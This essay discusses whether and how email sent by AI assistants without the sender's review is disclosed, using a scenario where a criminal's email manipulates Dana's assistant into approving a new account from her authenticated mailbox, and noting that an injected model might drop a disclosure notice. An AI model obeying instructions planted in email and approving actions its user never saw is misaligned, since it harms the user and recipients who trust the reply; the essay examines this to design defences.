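So far, the assistant has worked for the recipient, but the sender may have one too. Suppose a criminal uses an email to trick Dana's assistant into replying to the Northgate employee, "Yes, go ahead with the new account." The reply comes from Dana's mailbox, passes every check and matches her usual address, so everything the employee's assistant could report about the address would be correct, even though Dana never saw the message.

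OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) prohibits users from impersonating people without consent and from "misrepresenting or concealing the role of AI technology in tasks or interactions". The rule applies to users, not OpenAI, and the page doesn't explain whether sending an email without mentioning the agent counts as concealment. A strict reading would require a notice on every message the agent sends, while a looser one would prohibit only denying that an agent was involved.

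The way makers present their agents doesn't encourage disclosure. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, the September 2026 announcement of its always-on agents, calls them "an extension of you". That describes the relationship from the user's side, but the employee at the other end still needs to know whether Dana read the message.

Whether the sender read a message before it went out is a better test for disclosure than whether AI helped write it. If Dana types an email and an assistant corrects the grammar, or if the assistant drafts a reply that she reads and sends, she has taken responsibility for the words. If such emails had to be labeled, nearly all mail would soon carry the label, and recipients would learn little from it. The label could also expose people who use an assistant because they have a disability or are writing in a second language.

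When an agent sends a message that nobody has read, the recipient should be told plainly:

> Dana Reyes's assistant sent this message automatically. Dana has not reviewed it.

The mail software should add this line, because a model that follows instructions in a malicious email might leave it out. A matching header field would let the recipient's assistant include the information in its summary, as in "Dana's assistant replied that the account is approved; Dana has not reviewed the reply." Finance staff at Northgate could then refuse to treat an unreviewed message as authorisation for a payment.

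The notice will lead some recipients to take the reply less seriously or find it rude, and Dana may not want a customer to know that she delegated the conversation. She can avoid the notice by reading the message before it goes out. Few recipients will mind an automatic reply about a meeting time, but it is reasonable for her to spend an extra minute reading a message that gives an approval or makes a legal commitment.

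Makers are building other controls around agents. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the product asks for confirmation before high-impact actions, but its safeguards "don't eliminate all risks". These controls may stop a bad message from going out. If one gets through, the recipient can't see which rules the sender had set, so a notice would still be useful.

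A notice that an assistant wrote a message is good evidence only when it counts against the sender's interest. Criminals won't label their messages honestly, so a message without a notice may still have come from an agent. They could also use a notice to deceive. An email from mailhost.example that begins "Dana's assistant sent this message" gives the employee a ready explanation for the outside address and the unfamiliar style. Dana's real assistant should therefore send from her own authenticated domain, and the recipient's software should treat a claim to be her assistant from any other domain like any other name a stranger has typed.
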